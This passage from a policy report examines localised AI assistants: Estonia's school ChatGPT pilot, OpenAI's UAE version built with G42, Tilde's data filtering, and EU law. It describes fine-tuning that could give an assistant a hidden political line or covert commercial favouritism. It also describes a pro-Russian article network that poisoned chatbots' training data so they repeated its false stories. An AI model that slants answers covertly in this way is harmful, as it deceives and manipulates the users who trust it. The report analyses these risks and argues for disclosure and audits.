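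Estonia's localised version of ChatGPT is for schools. In February 2025, OpenAI announced an agreement to give upper secondary students and teachers ChatGPT Edu, its edition for educational institutions, starting with the 10th and 11th grades (OpenAI, 2025). The localised pilot adds Estonian curricula and teaching methods. Fàbregas Gomis (2026) reports in *Un ChatGPT que fa preguntes, l'estratègia d'Estònia per integrar la IA* that schools have tried a version that asks students questions.

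Teachers have adopted AI quickly. A survey at the end of 2024 found that 47% had never used it in their work. By spring 2026, 95% of nearly 800 teachers in the national AI Leap programme were using it, mostly ChatGPT, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026). The two figures are not strictly comparable, because teachers who join a programme about AI are more likely to use it than others.

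Students were less enthusiastic about the programme's own learning app, ITI. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's report on its work with schools, gives the app's average rating from 182 people as 3.07 out of 5. On a standard measure of whether users would recommend it, the share of critics exceeded the share of enthusiasts by 27.5 percentage points. Schools also differed widely. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), based on interviews with 33 students and teachers at five schools, reports that people at some of them didn't know how to create an account.

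OpenAI's report contains no measurements of learning yet, and the company acknowledges that use and satisfaction are not evidence of it. The pilot also can't show whether localisation improves recommendations, because teaching Estonian history better doesn't make ChatGPT better at recommending a plumber in Tartu. Researchers could easily test this by asking the ordinary and localised versions the same questions about banks, shops and services.

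Some of OpenAI's country partnerships have aims other than localisation. Its partnership with Chile, announced in November 2026, supports the use of AI in public administration, training for civil servants and local startups. These may be useful to Chile, but they don't make a Chilean who writes in Spanish more likely to get an answer for Chile instead of Mexico or Spain.

### When a government shapes the answers

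A government knows its own tax rules, school curriculum and emergency numbers better than any foreign company, but it also has political and commercial interests. Albergotti (2026) reports in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working with the technology group G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the country hoped the chatbot's political line would be consistent with the monarchy's.

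OpenAI officials say this version is for the government's own use and that the public will still have the global ChatGPT, with notices where Emirati law prohibits certain content. That limits the danger to ordinary users. But OpenAI's promise to disclose omissions covers services it offers directly to consumers, so it may not apply to a version for government offices. Civil servants who use the government version to prepare advice or answer the public could pass on its omissions without knowing about them.

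OpenAI's strictest rules, which apply everywhere, prohibit using its models for manipulation, for excluding people on a large scale or for eroding civic participation. Whether a consistently favourable tone about a ruling family breaks these rules is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI has an interest in the outcome. An Emirati investment company backed by G42 bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* lists new agreements on government services, energy, investment and education. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) reports that OpenAI signed them while seeking money from investors in the region.

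The technique for adapting ChatGPT makes hidden changes possible. Albergotti reports that OpenAI gives an existing model additional training instead of building a new one. The same process can teach a model to use a dialect, give the right emergency number or avoid criticising a minister. Users see only fluent, locally relevant answers, and may trust them more than answers from an obviously foreign assistant. A government that owns a bank or a phone company could profit if the assistant's recommendations favoured that company too slightly for customers to notice.

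Governments can also influence a model's answers when developers leave the training data unfiltered. Bergmanis and colleagues cite evidence that a pro-Russian network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to influence AI models, and that in an audit, ten leading chatbots repeated its false stories in about a third of their replies. Tilde therefore excluded websites banned under EU sanctions. It also removed groups of Russian documents with keywords about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects, which made up about 5% of the Russian text. This probably also removed honest writing on those subjects, which matters to Russian speakers in Tallinn. But Tilde has published what it did, so critics can dispute its choices.

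Disclosure of this kind is also the most practical safeguard for localised assistants. A company could publish the instructions a government gave it and the kinds of examples it used in training, and let outside researchers ask the local and global versions the same questions. The company could easily justify different answers about tax rules, but it would need to explain why the two versions list a different bank first.

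### Who pays, and what the law requires

Commercial developers have little reason to spend much on a language with fewer than a million speakers, so the public pays for much of the work. TildeOpen received money from an EU competition and Latvia's recovery plan, along with time on a European supercomputer. Because anyone can download the model, taxpayers in one country also pay for benefits in others, which is a good argument for funding at the European level. Estonia's AI Leap combines public and private money.

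Estonia probably has more influence over AI assistants as a customer than as a supplier of training text, because a government that buys an assistant can set conditions. According to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서*, OpenAI's report on schools recommends independent evaluations that suppliers cannot refuse. In Estonia, the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics has already done an independent analysis of the AI Leap programme's risks, including those from its use of data and its technology partners, which AI Leap presents on its website. A contract could also require the assistant to reach a minimum score on local questions and the supplier to publish which firms the assistant names most often.

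EU law has two different sets of rules on "systemic risk". The AI Act applies the term to the most powerful general-purpose models, and presumes a model is one of them if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. TildeOpen used about 3.6 × 10²³ by the usual estimate, nearly 30 times fewer. The Act's code of practice concentrates on four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation might include an assistant's hidden political line, but it would not include leaving a supermarket out of recommendations.

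Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, including smaller models, to respect copyright holders' decisions to opt out and to publish a summary of their training content. The summary could show Estonians roughly how much of their language was used to train a model, but the article does not require developers to include any Estonian.

The Digital Services Act is more relevant to recommendations. When ChatGPT was designated a very large online search engine, OpenAI was given four months to prepare for the Act's strictest obligations, so these begin around the end of December 2026. OpenAI must then assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

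The risks in the Act include harm to fundamental rights, such as non-discrimination and consumer protection, and the assessment must consider regional and linguistic aspects. An Estonian consumer group could argue that an assistant harms consumers in one language community if it regularly gives Estonians American deposit limits or sends them to shops that don't deliver. The argument seems strong for deposit limits and medicines. It is much weaker for a list of grocers that leaves out Selver, because lost sales for one firm are not among the listed risks and many users could easily find the shop themselves.

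It is also unclear whether the Act covers all of ChatGPT's answers, because it defines a search engine as a service that searches websites in response to a query. Answers that ChatGPT writes from its training alone fit this definition less well than answers from live search, but missing local knowledge matters most in answers written from training alone. OpenAI first assesses its own risks, and an auditor checks whether it has met its obligations, not whether Estonians get good advice. Unless the Commission or a court reads it broadly, the Act will probably do more to produce evidence about local recommendations than to require better ones.

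EU consumer law also bans search services from hiding that a firm has paid for a higher place, but the ban doesn't cover popularity bias, which involves no payment. These rules protect Basque and Estonian users whether or not their language has a state. People in New Zealand and Honduras depend instead on their own countries' consumer laws and on whatever improvements companies choose to make worldwide.
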